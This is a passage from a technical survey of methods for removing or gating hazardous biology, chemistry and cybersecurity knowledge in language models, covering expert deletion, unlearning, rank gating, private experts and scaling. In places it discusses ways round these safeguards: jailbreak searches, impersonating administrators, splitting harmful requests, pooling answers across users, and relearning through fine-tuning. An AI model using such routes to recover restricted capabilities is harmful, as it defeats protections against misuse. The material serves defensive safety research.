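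Languages separate more clearly. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 30 experts most used for languages with little training data, such as Swahili, barely overlap with the 30 most used for English or Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between Swahili and English was 0.04 in the early and late layers but 0.19 in the middle ones. The middle layers appear to handle meaning that languages share, and virology and immunology would have to separate in those layers.

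A different design can also produce more specialised experts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses very small experts that are easy to inspect, and classifies 15% of them as single-topic specialists, some in scientific or military topics.

### Training experts to be separable

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed pretraining so that groups of experts would form around subjects. They relied on the fact that most words in a document concern the same subject:

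1. For each document, the router averages its probabilities for each expert over all the tokens.
2. The d experts with the highest averages become the document's pool.
3. Every token in the document chooses its experts from that pool.

Nobody has to label the subjects, and different documents can have different pools. The researchers varied d at random so that the model would work with groups of any size. They also calculated the load-balancing penalty over many documents at once, because balancing over only a few would have scattered each document's tokens across too many experts.

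The main EMO model has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active for any token, and 128 experts per layer. The researchers trained it and a standard MoE of the same design on 1 trillion tokens. They then kept only the experts most relevant to one subject, such as biology or maths, and tested the models on exam questions in that subject.

| Experts kept | Drop in accuracy, EMO | Drop in accuracy, standard MoE |
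|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 point | About 10 points |
| 12.5% | About 3 points | About 15 points |

The standard model scored 42.4% on MMLU with all its experts, so losing 15 points would leave it close to the 25% expected from guessing. With all its experts, EMO did about as well as the standard model, scoring 0.4 points higher on MMLU and 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four other sets of tests.

These tests show that a small group of experts is enough to answer biology questions. Gating would require that the model can't answer them without those experts, but the other 75% of the experts might also contain a good deal of biological knowledge. The developer also doesn't choose how the experts are grouped, so virology and immunology papers could easily be routed to the same group.

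*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) offers a firmer guarantee by giving each dataset its own expert. It is designed to let organisations such as hospitals contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organisation starts with the same model, already trained on public text, and adds a copy of each layer's MLP as a second expert in that layer. It trains only these copies and their router rows on its private data. Developers then combine all the experts and router rows in one model, without training on all the data together.

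Training on a private dataset changes only that dataset's expert and router row, so deleting them removes all of the dataset's influence. The researchers mention a use close to gating, in which a model draws on toxic text for research into detecting it but not in a public product. They built models of up to 37 billion parameters and prepared seven separate datasets, including news, code and academic papers. Across 31 tasks, adding the experts improved on the public model by an average of 41% in relative terms.

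The main drawback is size, because each expert is a full copy of the public model's MLPs. The largest model uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters for each token, while EMO uses 1 billion of its 14 billion. The guarantee also applies only to a dataset, so a developer who wanted to remove a subject such as virology would still have to filter it out of the public text first, as with adapters.

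### Unlearning in a single expert

EMO and FlexOlmo can't help a developer who already has a finished MoE. Ordinary unlearning is an alternative, but it works badly on MoE models. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied gradient ascent to Qwen1.5-MoE. The model's WMDP score fell from 41.9% to 29.5%, but its MMLU score also fell, from 59.8% to 33.9%.

The researchers found that the router was undermining the unlearning. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, another MoE, six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer initially handled most of the hazardous text. As unlearning went on, the router sent this text to largely unrelated experts instead. Unlearning then damaged those experts, while the ones that held the knowledge went largely unused and unchanged. Freezing the router didn't help, because its input comes from earlier layers that unlearning had already altered.

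SEUF, short for Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework, prevents this shift. It measures how much routing weight each expert receives on a sample of forget data, selects the single highest-scoring expert in the whole model, and trains only that expert and its router. An extra loss keeps the router using it:

L_anchor = Σ (gᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is 1 for the selected expert and 0 for all others in the layer. The table shows the results with RMU, and its last row is for a randomly chosen expert.

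| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.5% |
| RMU | 26.1% | 35.6% | 25.3% | 45.4% |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4% | 53.5% | 28.6% | 54.2% |
| RMU on a random expert | 35.1% | 59.5% | 27.2% | 51.8% |

SEUF preserved far more general ability while changing only 0.06% of the parameters. But it probably did not erase the hazardous knowledge, because it altered only one expert in one layer, while several experts in every layer processed the hazardous text. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, altering a random expert lowered the WMDP score slightly more than altering the selected one. This suggests that SEUF disrupts how the model processes the text more than it removes knowledge.

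Zhuang and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak search against a SEUF model, using a different benchmark, and the search recovered nothing. A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so this did not test whether the model could relearn what was removed. The public version still contains every expert, including the overwritten one, and anyone with the weights can retrain them.

### Moving knowledge into new experts

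In October 2026, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory published a method that deletes experts instead of overwriting them. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, call it REX, short for Relocating into Removable Experts. It starts from a finished MoE, so it doesn't require a new pretraining run, and has six steps:

1. **Find the relevant experts.** The researchers count how often the router chooses each expert on hazardous text and on general text, and subtract the second frequency from the first. An expert with frequencies of 32% and 30% scores only 2 points, while one with 15% and 3% scores 12. This avoids picking experts that are busy on everything.
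2. **Copy them.** In every layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their router rows. They then scale down the originals, by half for biology in Qwen3.5. Unchanged originals would compete with the copies for hazardous text, and setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.
3. **Mask the gradients.** As in SGTM, hazardous text can update only the copies among the experts, general text can update only the originals, and the copies are inactive on general text. Both kinds of text update the router, while attention and the shared experts stay frozen.
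4. **Steer the router.** Two extra losses send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them.
5. **Delete and clean up.** The researchers remove the copies and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining experts in a few early layers.
6. **Fine-tune and delete again.** They put the copies back, fine-tune the whole model to follow instructions, and remove the copies once more for the public version. Authorised users get the version that still has them.

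One of the steering losses concerns how much routing weight the copies receive. For biology in Qwen3.5, it penalises the router if they receive less than 75% of the weight on hazardous text or more than 2% on general text. The other loss compares their scores with the cutoff for being chosen:

L_rank = max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

Here h is the highest score of any copy on a general token, and s is the lowest score among the originals the router chooses. The penalty is zero once s exceeds h by at least 0.1. If s is 1.50 and h is 1.45, the gap is 0.05 short of that, so the penalty is 0.05.

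Steering worked well on hazardous biology text, raising the copies' share of the routing weight from 17–27% to 65–76%. On general text the share remained much lower, though it reached 20% in one model.

### Results on three models

Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and Intern-S2, a model for scientific work. The table gives the biology results before the final round of fine-tuning.

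| Model | WMDP, original | WMDP, copies attached | WMDP, copies deleted | MMLU, original to deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 82.4% to 77.2% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 85.0% to 81.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 74.3% to 68.7% |

In Qwen3.5, deleting the copies lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 points and the MMLU score by 2.9. The public version scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original model.

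The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of instructions and compared REX with nine unlearning methods. On Qwen3.5, the WMDP score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU. Of those nine methods, only gradient ascent had scored lower than RMU before fine-tuning, and it had ruined the model's general ability. Among the methods that avoided such damage, REX had the lowest final score on all three models. It ended at 55.0% on Intern-S2 and 41.3% on Gemma 4, compared with 82.0% and 60.8% for RMU.

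Cybersecurity knowledge returned less. Fine-tuning changed Qwen3.5's WMDP cybersecurity score from 28.2% to 27.3% with REX, and from 27.5% to 40.6% with RMU.

### How much the deletion contributes

The 48.4-point drop suggests that the copies held nearly all of the model's hazardous biology knowledge. Jin and colleagues draw that conclusion, but their own ablations contradict it. They tested the deletion and the RMU clean-up separately, with these WMDP biology scores:

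| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Deletion only | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Clean-up only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Deletion and clean-up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |

In Qwen3.5, deleting experts alone removed 35% of the original model's lead over chance, clean-up with RMU alone removed 71%, and the two together removed 87%. In Gemma 4, deletion alone removed 16%. Most of the immediate drop therefore comes from RMU, which mainly hides knowledge.

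Deleting the copies from Qwen3.5 lowered its score by 18.9 points before the clean-up and by 48.4 points after it. The copies had not changed in between, so the extra 29.5 points can't reflect new knowledge in them. A likely explanation is that the clean-up scrambled some of the remaining experts, and the copies let hazardous text bypass the damage and reach knowledge still stored in the rest of the model.

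"Relocation" also overstates what happened in Qwen3.5. The researchers kept the copied experts fixed during the biology training, so hazardous text changed only the router. The copies contained knowledge copied from the original experts, and the method worked by weakening the originals and redirecting the hazardous text to the copies.

The effect still depended on which experts were removed. Removing the copies lowered Intern-S2's WMDP score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing eight random original experts per layer instead lowered it only to an average of 78.9%.

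### Why the order of fine-tuning matters

The fine-tuning data was ordinary instruction data from which the researchers had removed the life-science subsets. This data could have taught the models very little hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge that returned must already have been in the weights.

The comparison with RMU also depends on when the copies were removed. The researchers fine-tuned the REX models with the copies attached, then deleted the copies. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but an outsider who downloads the public version can't, because it doesn't include the copies. The researchers also fine-tuned models after deleting the copies, which is closer to the outsider's position. The table gives WMDP biology scores after the same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning.

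| What the researchers fine-tuned | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with clean-up only | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Model without the copies, after clean-up | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Model with the copies, deleted afterwards | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored 63.0%, almost the same as the 62.9% from deletion without the RMU clean-up. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, so fine-tuning undid nearly all of RMU's effect in both models. The effect of deletion lasted, leaving scores about 16 points lower than in models that had received only the clean-up. This is an advantage over unlearning, but it is much smaller than the difference between 42.8% and 78.3%.

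Jin and colleagues argue that keeping the copies attached helps because the router sends biology-related text to them, so removing the copies also removes the updates from that text. This proposed mechanism resembles absorption in gradient routing. But the data contained little biology, so the explanation requires the router to send other text to the copies too.

The researchers did not report a relearning test on hazardous text. An outsider with a collection of virology papers might recover more than 63.0%, possibly with far fewer than 250 million tokens.

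### What remains in the public model

Some hazardous knowledge stays in the original experts, and some is in the attention layers and shared experts, which the relocation training does not change. The clean-up adjusts the shared experts in only a few early layers and does not change the attention layers. The researchers acknowledge that deleting experts can't remove this knowledge.

The WMDP scores don't show exactly how much knowledge remains. After fine-tuning, the public Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% and Intern-S2 scored 55.0%, compared with 25% for random guessing. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions, so Qwen3.5's score could reflect test-taking shortcuts, remaining knowledge or both. Intern-S2's score is harder to explain without remaining knowledge.

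The public versions also lost much of their knowledge of ordinary biology. Before the final fine-tuning, Qwen3.5's score on ten biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its score on all other subjects fell by only 2.7 points. Fine-tuning raised the biology and health score to 72.8%. The people in the opening case who want help with a blood test or a biology course would notice this loss. In Intern-S2, the score on these subjects was 85.8% after clean-up alone and 68.2% when the researchers also deleted the copies, so the more durable method did more harm to neighbouring fields.

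The vetted laboratory would lose much less. With the copies attached, the fine-tuned models scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on WMDP than the original models did after the same fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues built separate models for biology and cybersecurity, so their results don't show whether one model could hold removable experts for both.

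## Setting a different capability level for each user

REX produces two versions of a model, one for the public and one for authorised users. Per-user gating instead keeps one set of weights on the developer's servers and configures it for each request. The server can run the model with virology knowledge available for a vetted laboratory, then without it for the next user. The developer can also widen or narrow one customer's access without retraining the model or affecting anyone else.

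Roland and colleagues regard training separate models for different users as the gold standard of access control. A developer could come close to this with a single model that serves GRAM's 16 profiles, but would have to pretrain it with GRAM's modules. Other researchers have tried to add access control to models that have already been trained.

### Checking who is asking

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed tying a model's answers to verified facts about the user. For example, a vaccine researcher and an attacker could use the same words to ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, so a system that relies only on the text has to answer both or refuse both. If it answers both, the attacker can split a harmful request into a series of ordinary-looking questions.

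Under the proposal, the developer would take four steps:

1. **Define categories.** Experts sort sensitive knowledge by field and level of risk.
2. **Set a check for each category.** Basic biology needs none, moderate-risk material needs proof of identity, and high-risk material needs a credential such as a biosafety certificate.
3. **Classify the output.** The system works out which category an answer belongs to while the model is writing it.
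4. **Respond.** The system compares the category with the user's credentials, then answers, refuses or keeps a closer log.

The third step is the hardest. Training a separate model for each set of permissions would be robust but impractical. External classifiers already work, but they are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and attackers can exploit the difference. Wybitul therefore suggests building small expert modules into the model by combining gradient routing with UNDO, the method that distils an unlearned model. For example, the model would activate a virology module whenever an answer required virology knowledge. An outside program would detect this and stop the answer if the user lacked permission.

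A user who tricked the model into leaving the module off would also lose the knowledge stored there. This safeguard works only if the module holds nearly all of that knowledge. If too much leaked into the model's other parameters, the model could answer from those without triggering the check. Wybitul describes the approach as "entirely theoretical" and reports no experiments.

The proposal also estimates the inconvenience to users. Topics related to pathogens made up about 0.85% of a dataset of 1 million conversations with Claude, so even a crude system that required verification for all of them would affect few requests. But those requests are unlikely to be spread evenly among users, and a biologist might run into the check every day.

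Wybitul leaves several problems open. Some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. Researchers in some countries may be unable to get a recognised certificate, and linking users' real identities to their questions creates a risk of surveillance. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes a similar scheme for cybersecurity, with filters that let only authorised researchers request help with exploits.

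### Cutting the rank of a weight matrix

*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, January 2026) describes a way to vary capability inside the model itself. It applies the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which a request gets only the access it needs. A monitor gathers information about the request, an allocator chooses a privilege level, and an enforcer applies that level inside the model.

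The enforcer relies on splitting a weight matrix W into two factors, B and A, whose product is close to W. At privilege level g, the model uses only the first g columns of B and the first g rows of A:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g·a_g

Here bᵢ is column i of B and aᵢ is row i of A. The rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output, is at most the number of terms.

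Take a matrix of rank 4. Suppose that for one token, multiplying the input by A gives the four numbers 2, 1, 3 and 1, and that the columns of B are:

b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 1)

b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 1)

b₃ = (0, 0, 1, 1)

b₄ = (1, 1, 0, 0)

The full matrix and the version cut to rank 2 then give these outputs:

Rank 4: 2b₁ + 1b₂ + 3b₃ + 1b₄ = (3, 2, 3, 6)

Rank 2: 2b₁ + 1b₂ = (2, 1, 0, 3)

At rank 2, the third number is zero for every input, because neither b₁ nor b₂ contributes to it. Later layers can't use whatever information that number carried. The output still has four numbers, so the rest of the model runs as usual, and the server can restore the missing terms for the next request.

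Cutting an ordinary model in this way ruins it. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models at full rank and at a randomly chosen lower rank in every training step. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters.

Rank was only loosely related to capability. With one sixteenth of its full rank, Llama-3.2-1B still scored 98% at judging whether brackets were balanced. At the same fraction, Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from nearly 100% to 78% at finding a short string inside a longer one. The researchers don't claim that any particular rank corresponds to a particular capability. To suppress a subject, they search for a few matrices where cuts harm that subject more than others. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they found cuts that lowered chemistry scores, or chemistry and biology scores together, and reported no loss in the subjects they wanted to keep.

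### Restricting biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata extended rank gating to many users in *Capability-Gated Language Models* (September 2026). Their main model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 84 MLP matrices. They gave each matrix ten possible ranks, so there are 10⁸⁴ configurations. A gateway would check the user's identity and look up their assigned configuration.

The researchers searched for three restrictions, one for each hazard domain in WMDP, aiming to keep the rise in perplexity on general text within 10%. Each restriction cuts only four or five matrices.

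With so many configurations to choose from, a search can find one that happens to fail on particular questions without suppressing the subject. To guard against this, Vanagas and colleagues split every benchmark in two, used one half for the search, and looked at the other half only once, at the end. The table gives the drops in percentage points. The related subjects are college biology, chemistry and computer science.

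| Restriction | WMDP drop, search half | WMDP drop, held-out half | Lead over chance removed, held-out half | Drop in related subjects, held-out half | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 9% | 1.7 | 9% |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 23% | 2.3 | 10% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 (a rise) | None | 0.6 | 12% |

About half of the biology effect and a third of the chemistry effect remained on the held-out questions, while the cybersecurity effect disappeared. Scores in the related subjects had risen on the half of the questions used for the search, but they fell on the held-out half. The model answered about 61% of the held-out biology questions correctly with the biology restriction on, compared with 65% without it. This difference is far too small to give the public and a vetted laboratory meaningfully different levels of capability.

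The restrictions were also barely selective. On the held-out questions, all three lowered the biology score by 3.8 or 3.9 points, even the one for cybersecurity. The biology restriction also lowered scores in distant subjects, such as philosophy and history, by 2.9 points.

The results for SmolLM2-1.7B, a model from a different family, were similarly uneven. The biology score fell by 10.1 points on the search half and 6.1 on the held-out half, and the cybersecurity score fell by 7.9 and 2.5. The chemistry score fell by 7.4 points on the search half but rose by 4.1 on the held-out half.

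Vanagas and colleagues also used linear probes to check whether the Qwen3 restrictions removed knowledge or only hid it. They compared the drop in the model's own accuracy with the drop in what a probe could read from its final layer. The difference between the two drops was at most 13% of the difference for a version of the model that computed its answers normally and then scrambled them, so they concluded that the restrictions mostly remove knowledge. But a restriction that lowers a score by only 3.8 points could hardly produce a large difference, even if it hid knowledge without removing any.

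### What happens when restrictions are combined

If a user is barred from both biology and chemistry, the server runs each matrix at the lower of the ranks set by the two restrictions. Vanagas and colleagues asked whether this combination still suppresses each subject and leaves the model useful.

Combining restrictions mostly preserves the suppression that each achieves alone. It would always do so if cutting a matrix never improved the model's answers to dangerous questions, but in 383 of 2,016 measurements of single cuts, the score rose, by as much as 4.3 points. In 180 comparisons on held-out questions, a combination suppressed a subject less than the single restriction did in only 35 cases, and the difference was never more than 2.4 points. In Qwen3, applying the biology and chemistry restrictions together lowered the biology score by 6.8 points and the chemistry score by 6.9, more than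 either restriction did alone.

Usefulness can collapse, however, even if each restriction is harmless by itself. On a multiple-choice question, a model chooses the answer with the highest internal score. Suppose the correct answer to a history question leads the best wrong answer by 1.0, and each restriction reduces that lead by 0.6:

| Restrictions applied | Lead of the correct answer | Model's answer |
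|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Right |
| Biology only | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | Right |
| Chemistry only | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | Right |
| Both | 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 | Wrong |

If the correct answer had the same lead on every question in a history test, the model would score 100% under either restriction and 0% under both. This is because the restrictions' effects on the lead add up, but accuracy falls only when the lead drops below zero. A developer therefore can't work out how much a combination lowers accuracy from how much each restriction lowers it alone, and has to test every combination that users will actually get.

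The researchers saw this in both models. Qwen3 answered 92 of the held-out questions in related subjects correctly with either the biology or the chemistry restriction applied alone, but got three of those wrong with both applied together. Its perplexity rose by 18% with those two restrictions and by 37% with all three. In SmolLM2, no single restriction lowered scores in distant subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered them by 17.1.

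### Users who pool their answers

Suppose one customer has access to biology but not chemistry, and another has the reverse. They can pass each other questions, so together they do at least as well in each subject as the one who has access to it. Restrictions that work on individual users therefore may not work on a group.

To rule this out, Vanagas and colleagues say a developer must also test the model with every matrix set to the highest rank that any group member has. This test is needed even if every member has the same subject blocked. If the developer blocks virology for one user by cutting some matrices, and for another by cutting different ones, taking the highest rank for each matrix restores the full model. In Qwen3, this happened in three of the four possible groupings of the three restrictions. Users who only exchange answers might not recover everything the full model can do,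 but the developer would have no guarantee that they couldn't.

Giving everyone barred from virology the same virology cuts would solve this part of the problem, because the highest rank among them would still be the restricted one. A vetted scientist could still pass on answers. Any form of per-user gating has this weakness, so vetting and monitoring outside the model are still needed.

### Extra experts for authorised requests

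Rank gating is meant to remove a capability from a model that already has it. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) instead added parameters that only authorised requests can use. They froze Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and trained 16 private experts in each of two late layers. In those layers, the server's record of the user's permissions determines whether the router can choose from the private experts or only from the original ones. The prompt cannot override this restriction, and a missing or damaged record is treated as denying access.

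The switch stopped the model from running any private expert in all 96 cases where access should have been denied. The tests included users who impersonated administrators and batches that mixed authorised and unauthorised requests. A LoRA adapter behind a similar switch still made 1,225 calls while it was supposed to be off, though this was only 0.04% of the number it made while on.

The benefit to authorised users was less consistent. Huang and Singh trained the private experts to use software tools. On one benchmark, these experts raised the success rate from 50.7% to 72.0%. On another, which the researchers had kept sealed until the end, the model scored 14.4% with the experts and 15.0% without them.

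This design controls which parameters run, but the public model keeps everything it already knew. Private experts, like adapters, could therefore restrict access to virology knowledge only if that knowledge had been filtered out of the base model's training data.

### When users can change the weights

Rank gating and private experts both assume that users can only send requests and read the answers, and cannot change the weights or their own configuration. Both also require the gateway to identify each user correctly. Rauba and colleagues warn that adaptive prompting may recover suppressed capabilities even under these conditions, and that fine-tuning may also recover them.

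Neither method protects an open-weight release. A rank-gated model contains all of its factors, so anyone who downloads it can run every matrix at full rank without retraining. The developer could withhold the private experts from a public release, but authorised users would then have to use the developer's servers or receive the experts separately.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel et al., 2026) proposes a secret key for public weights. The key is a list of attention heads and neurons to swap between layers, affecting about 5% of the parameters. The model behaves like an ordinary public model until the swaps rearrange its weights into a network that has the restricted capability. The developer has to pretrain the model to work in both arrangements, then fine-tune the rearranged version on private data.

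In a model with 180 million parameters, the keyed version learned all 400 invented biographies, while the public version recalled none. The researchers then fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies, and it still recalled nothing from the other half. Random parts of the key were almost useless unless they covered more than 90% of it.

These results suggest that the key hides stored facts well, but an outsider with enough virology text could still teach the public version the subject from scratch, as they could with a filtered model. El Feghali and colleagues tested only three kinds of attack, on models of up to 650 million parameters, and gave no formal proof of security. They also found that private fine-tuning leaves traces in the weights that partly reveal which parameters the key moves. If an authorised user leaked the key, it would unlock every downloaded copy, and the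 developer could not revoke it.

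## What the experiments leave untested at frontier scale

Researchers have tested most methods, including the secret key, only on models far smaller than those in use. The table lists the largest model on which they tested how well each main method removes knowledge.

| Method | Largest model | Training data | Measure | From scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 6.9 billion | 550 billion tokens of web and scientific text | WMDP | Yes |
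| SGTM | 254 million | Wikipedia, 3.7 billion tokens | Loss | Yes |
| NULLs | 1 billion | About 6 million Wikipedia articles | Recall of facts, loss | Yes |
| GRAM | 5 billion | About 100 billion tokens of web text, code and papers | Loss, as a compute ratio | Yes |
| Adapters on a filtered base | 5 billion | As for GRAM | Loss, as a compute ratio | Yes |
| RMU | About 47 billion in total (Mixtral 8x7B) | Brief fine-tuning on forget and retain data | WMDP | No |
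| UNDO | 2 billion | Text equal to 0.015% of the original data | WMDP | No |
| REX | 35 billion in total | Further training on hazardous and general text | WMDP | No |

Chen and colleagues did not publish the size of their filtered model, so it could be larger than the one in the first row.

The methods that build modules into a model during pretraining have been tested only up to 5 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues reached 35 billion with REX because they started from finished mixture-of-experts models instead of pretraining their own, though each token uses only about 3 billion of those parameters. FlexOlmo is slightly larger, at 37 billion, but it can't remove a subject that its public training text covers.

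The most durable removal has therefore been in models too weak to help an attacker much. REX started from models that answered about 80% of the WMDP biology questions, but it left more of the knowledge in them. Jin and colleagues also tried SGTM's gradient masking alone on one of these finished models, Intern-S2. After they deleted the new experts, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP biology, down from 83.4%. Masking that works during pretraining evidently removes much less once the knowledge is in the weights.

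### GRAM, adapters and filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes with GRAM, with LoRA adapters, and on filtered data, and compared them with baselines trained on all the data. They used about 20 tokens of core text per parameter, a common ratio for minimizing loss with a given amount of compute. At every size, the four restricted domains together had 1% as much text as the core.

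The relearning test used the same sample of about 500,000 tokens per domain at every model size. The fourth column gives the sample's size relative to the domain's training text.

| Parameters | Core tokens | Tokens per restricted domain | Relearning sample | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.96 billion | 2.4 million | 22% | 3 |
| 100 million | 2.1 billion | 5 million | 10% | 3 |
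| 200 million | 4.0 billion | 10 million | 5% | 3 |
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 20 million | 2.6% | 3 |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 40 million | 1.3% | 3 |
| 2 billion | 40.3 billion | 101 million | 0.5% | 1 |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 249 million | 0.2% | 1 |

With filtering, the compute ratios on core text and on the retained domain stayed about the same across the whole range of model sizes, while the ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. The ratio after relearning started well above the ratio on removed domains and came closer to it at larger sizes. GRAM and adapters stayed close to filtering on nearly every measure.

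The exception was the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model, which did unexpectedly well on its retained domain. For this model, the researchers dropped the shortcut of using one type of text per update but kept the extra repetition of restricted text that had compensated for it in smaller GRAM models. They believe GRAM would have matched filtering and adapters with the right setting. The change probably didn't affect the trend on removed domains, because dropping the shortcut at 200 million parameters barely changed the ratio for those domains. But with only one run per method at the two largest sizes, nobody knows how much those results would vary by chance.

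In this series, the researchers removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp but always retained virology, so the results don't directly measure how well virology can be removed. Their blog post describes the widening gap as one in virology, which doesn't match the set-up in their paper.

Lisp may also account for much of the trend, and a niche programming language is much easier to separate from general text than a branch of biology. At 800 million parameters, GRAM's ratios with only virology on were 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity, an average of 0.49. A fall in the Lisp ratio alone from 0.70 to 0.07 would have lowered the average from 0.70 to 0.49.

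The test's design partly explains the relearning result. The sample was more than a fifth of each domain's training text for the smallest models but about a five-hundredth for the largest, so it would probably have restored less in the larger models regardless. Roland and colleagues say they expected this. To use the same proportion of text at 5 billion parameters as at 50 million, an attacker would have needed about 54 million tokens.

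### SGTM's leakage from 8 million to 64 million parameters

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in models of 8 million to 64 million parameters trained on the bilingual stories. Larger models got more text, but the module always had one attention head and 64 neurons per layer, so it became a smaller part of the network. Even so, larger models leaked less, whatever share of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

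The researchers contrast this with filtering, citing work on data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous documents, filters would have to be more accurate for larger models. The comparison is loose, however, because a planted behaviour may need only a few documents, while a working knowledge of virology builds up over many.

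The range is also short. The largest model in this series has about an eightieth as many parameters as the largest GRAM model. And leakage is a share, so the amount of knowledge that gets through also depends on how much text the classifier misses. Suppose that it misses 1 billion tokens of virology in a frontier model's training data, and that leakage is 0.5%, the lowest value in the 64-million-parameter model:

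0.5% × 1,000,000,000 = 5,000,000

The kept parameters would learn as much as an ordinary model learns from 5 million tokens of virology. They would learn the same amount in a still larger model with half the leakage but twice as much missed text.

### Why removal improves with size, and what could stop it

Roland and colleagues describe their explanation for the trend, that larger models learn more of what is specific to a field, as speculation.

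Another series shows the same trend more strongly. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford reported results from filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, to remove medical knowledge while keeping the neighbouring field of biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. That is a compute ratio of about 0.00014, compared with about 0.65 for filtering out virology at 800 million parameters.

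Much of this difference probably comes from the labels. Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets, so the "virology" label covered only a collection of research papers. The core text was 83% educational web pages, which must have included many about viruses, and those pages stayed in the training data. How much a filtered model knows depends on how thoroughly the developer finds the relevant text, as well as on the model's size.

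The trend could weaken at frontier scale. A frontier model trains on hundreds of times more general text than the largest GRAM model did. That text contains more unlabelled virology and more material from which the model can infer what is missing. A frontier model is also better at drawing inferences. If this ability grows faster than the amount of knowledge specific to virology, the gap could stop widening.

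The experiments also kept each restricted domain at 0.25% of the core text. For a model trained on 40 trillion tokens, that would be 100 billion tokens of virology, probably more than the field has published, so the developer would have to use a smaller share or repeat the text. Roland and colleagues warn that their methods may behave differently from filtering, and from one another, when text repeats or when restricted domains make up a larger share. The experiments also used dense models, while many frontier models are mixtures of experts.

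### The distance to a frontier model

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A common estimate allows two operations per parameter per token for the prediction and four for the gradients:

Compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The two ends of the GRAM series, counting the restricted domains, come to:

Smallest: 6 × (5 × 10⁷) × (9.7 × 10⁸) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁷

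Largest: 6 × (5 × 10⁹) × (1.004 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.0 × 10²¹

The largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to outside estimates. Developers rarely publish the figure, and newer models may have used more.

5 × 10²⁶ / 3.0 × 10²¹ ≈ 170,000

The series covers a factor of about 10,000 in compute. Applying its trend to a frontier model requires extrapolating it by a further factor of 170,000. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would produce a dense model of about 2 trillion parameters.

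The largest filtered model in the table took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, and a frontier run would take about 22,000 times as many. Training a GRAM model with 50 billion parameters would take 100 times as much compute as the largest GRAM model so far, and a frontier run would still be about 1,700 times larger.

The compute ratio also does not show how much a large model would still know, because it compares the model with a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that bigger models remain better in absolute terms at the capabilities targeted for removal. If the ratio for virology fell to 0.1 in a frontier model, the public version would predict virology text as well as the full model did after a tenth of its training. That tenth would be 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 17,000 times the compute of the entire 5-billion-parameter run.

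Even a 7,000-fold slowdown, as in the medical experiment, would leave a frontier model equivalent to an ordinary model trained with about 7 × 10²² operations, more than 20 times the compute used to train the largest GRAM model. Whether that is safe depends on what a model at that level can help someone do, which the slowdown ratio doesn't measure.

### Real tasks and neighbouring fields

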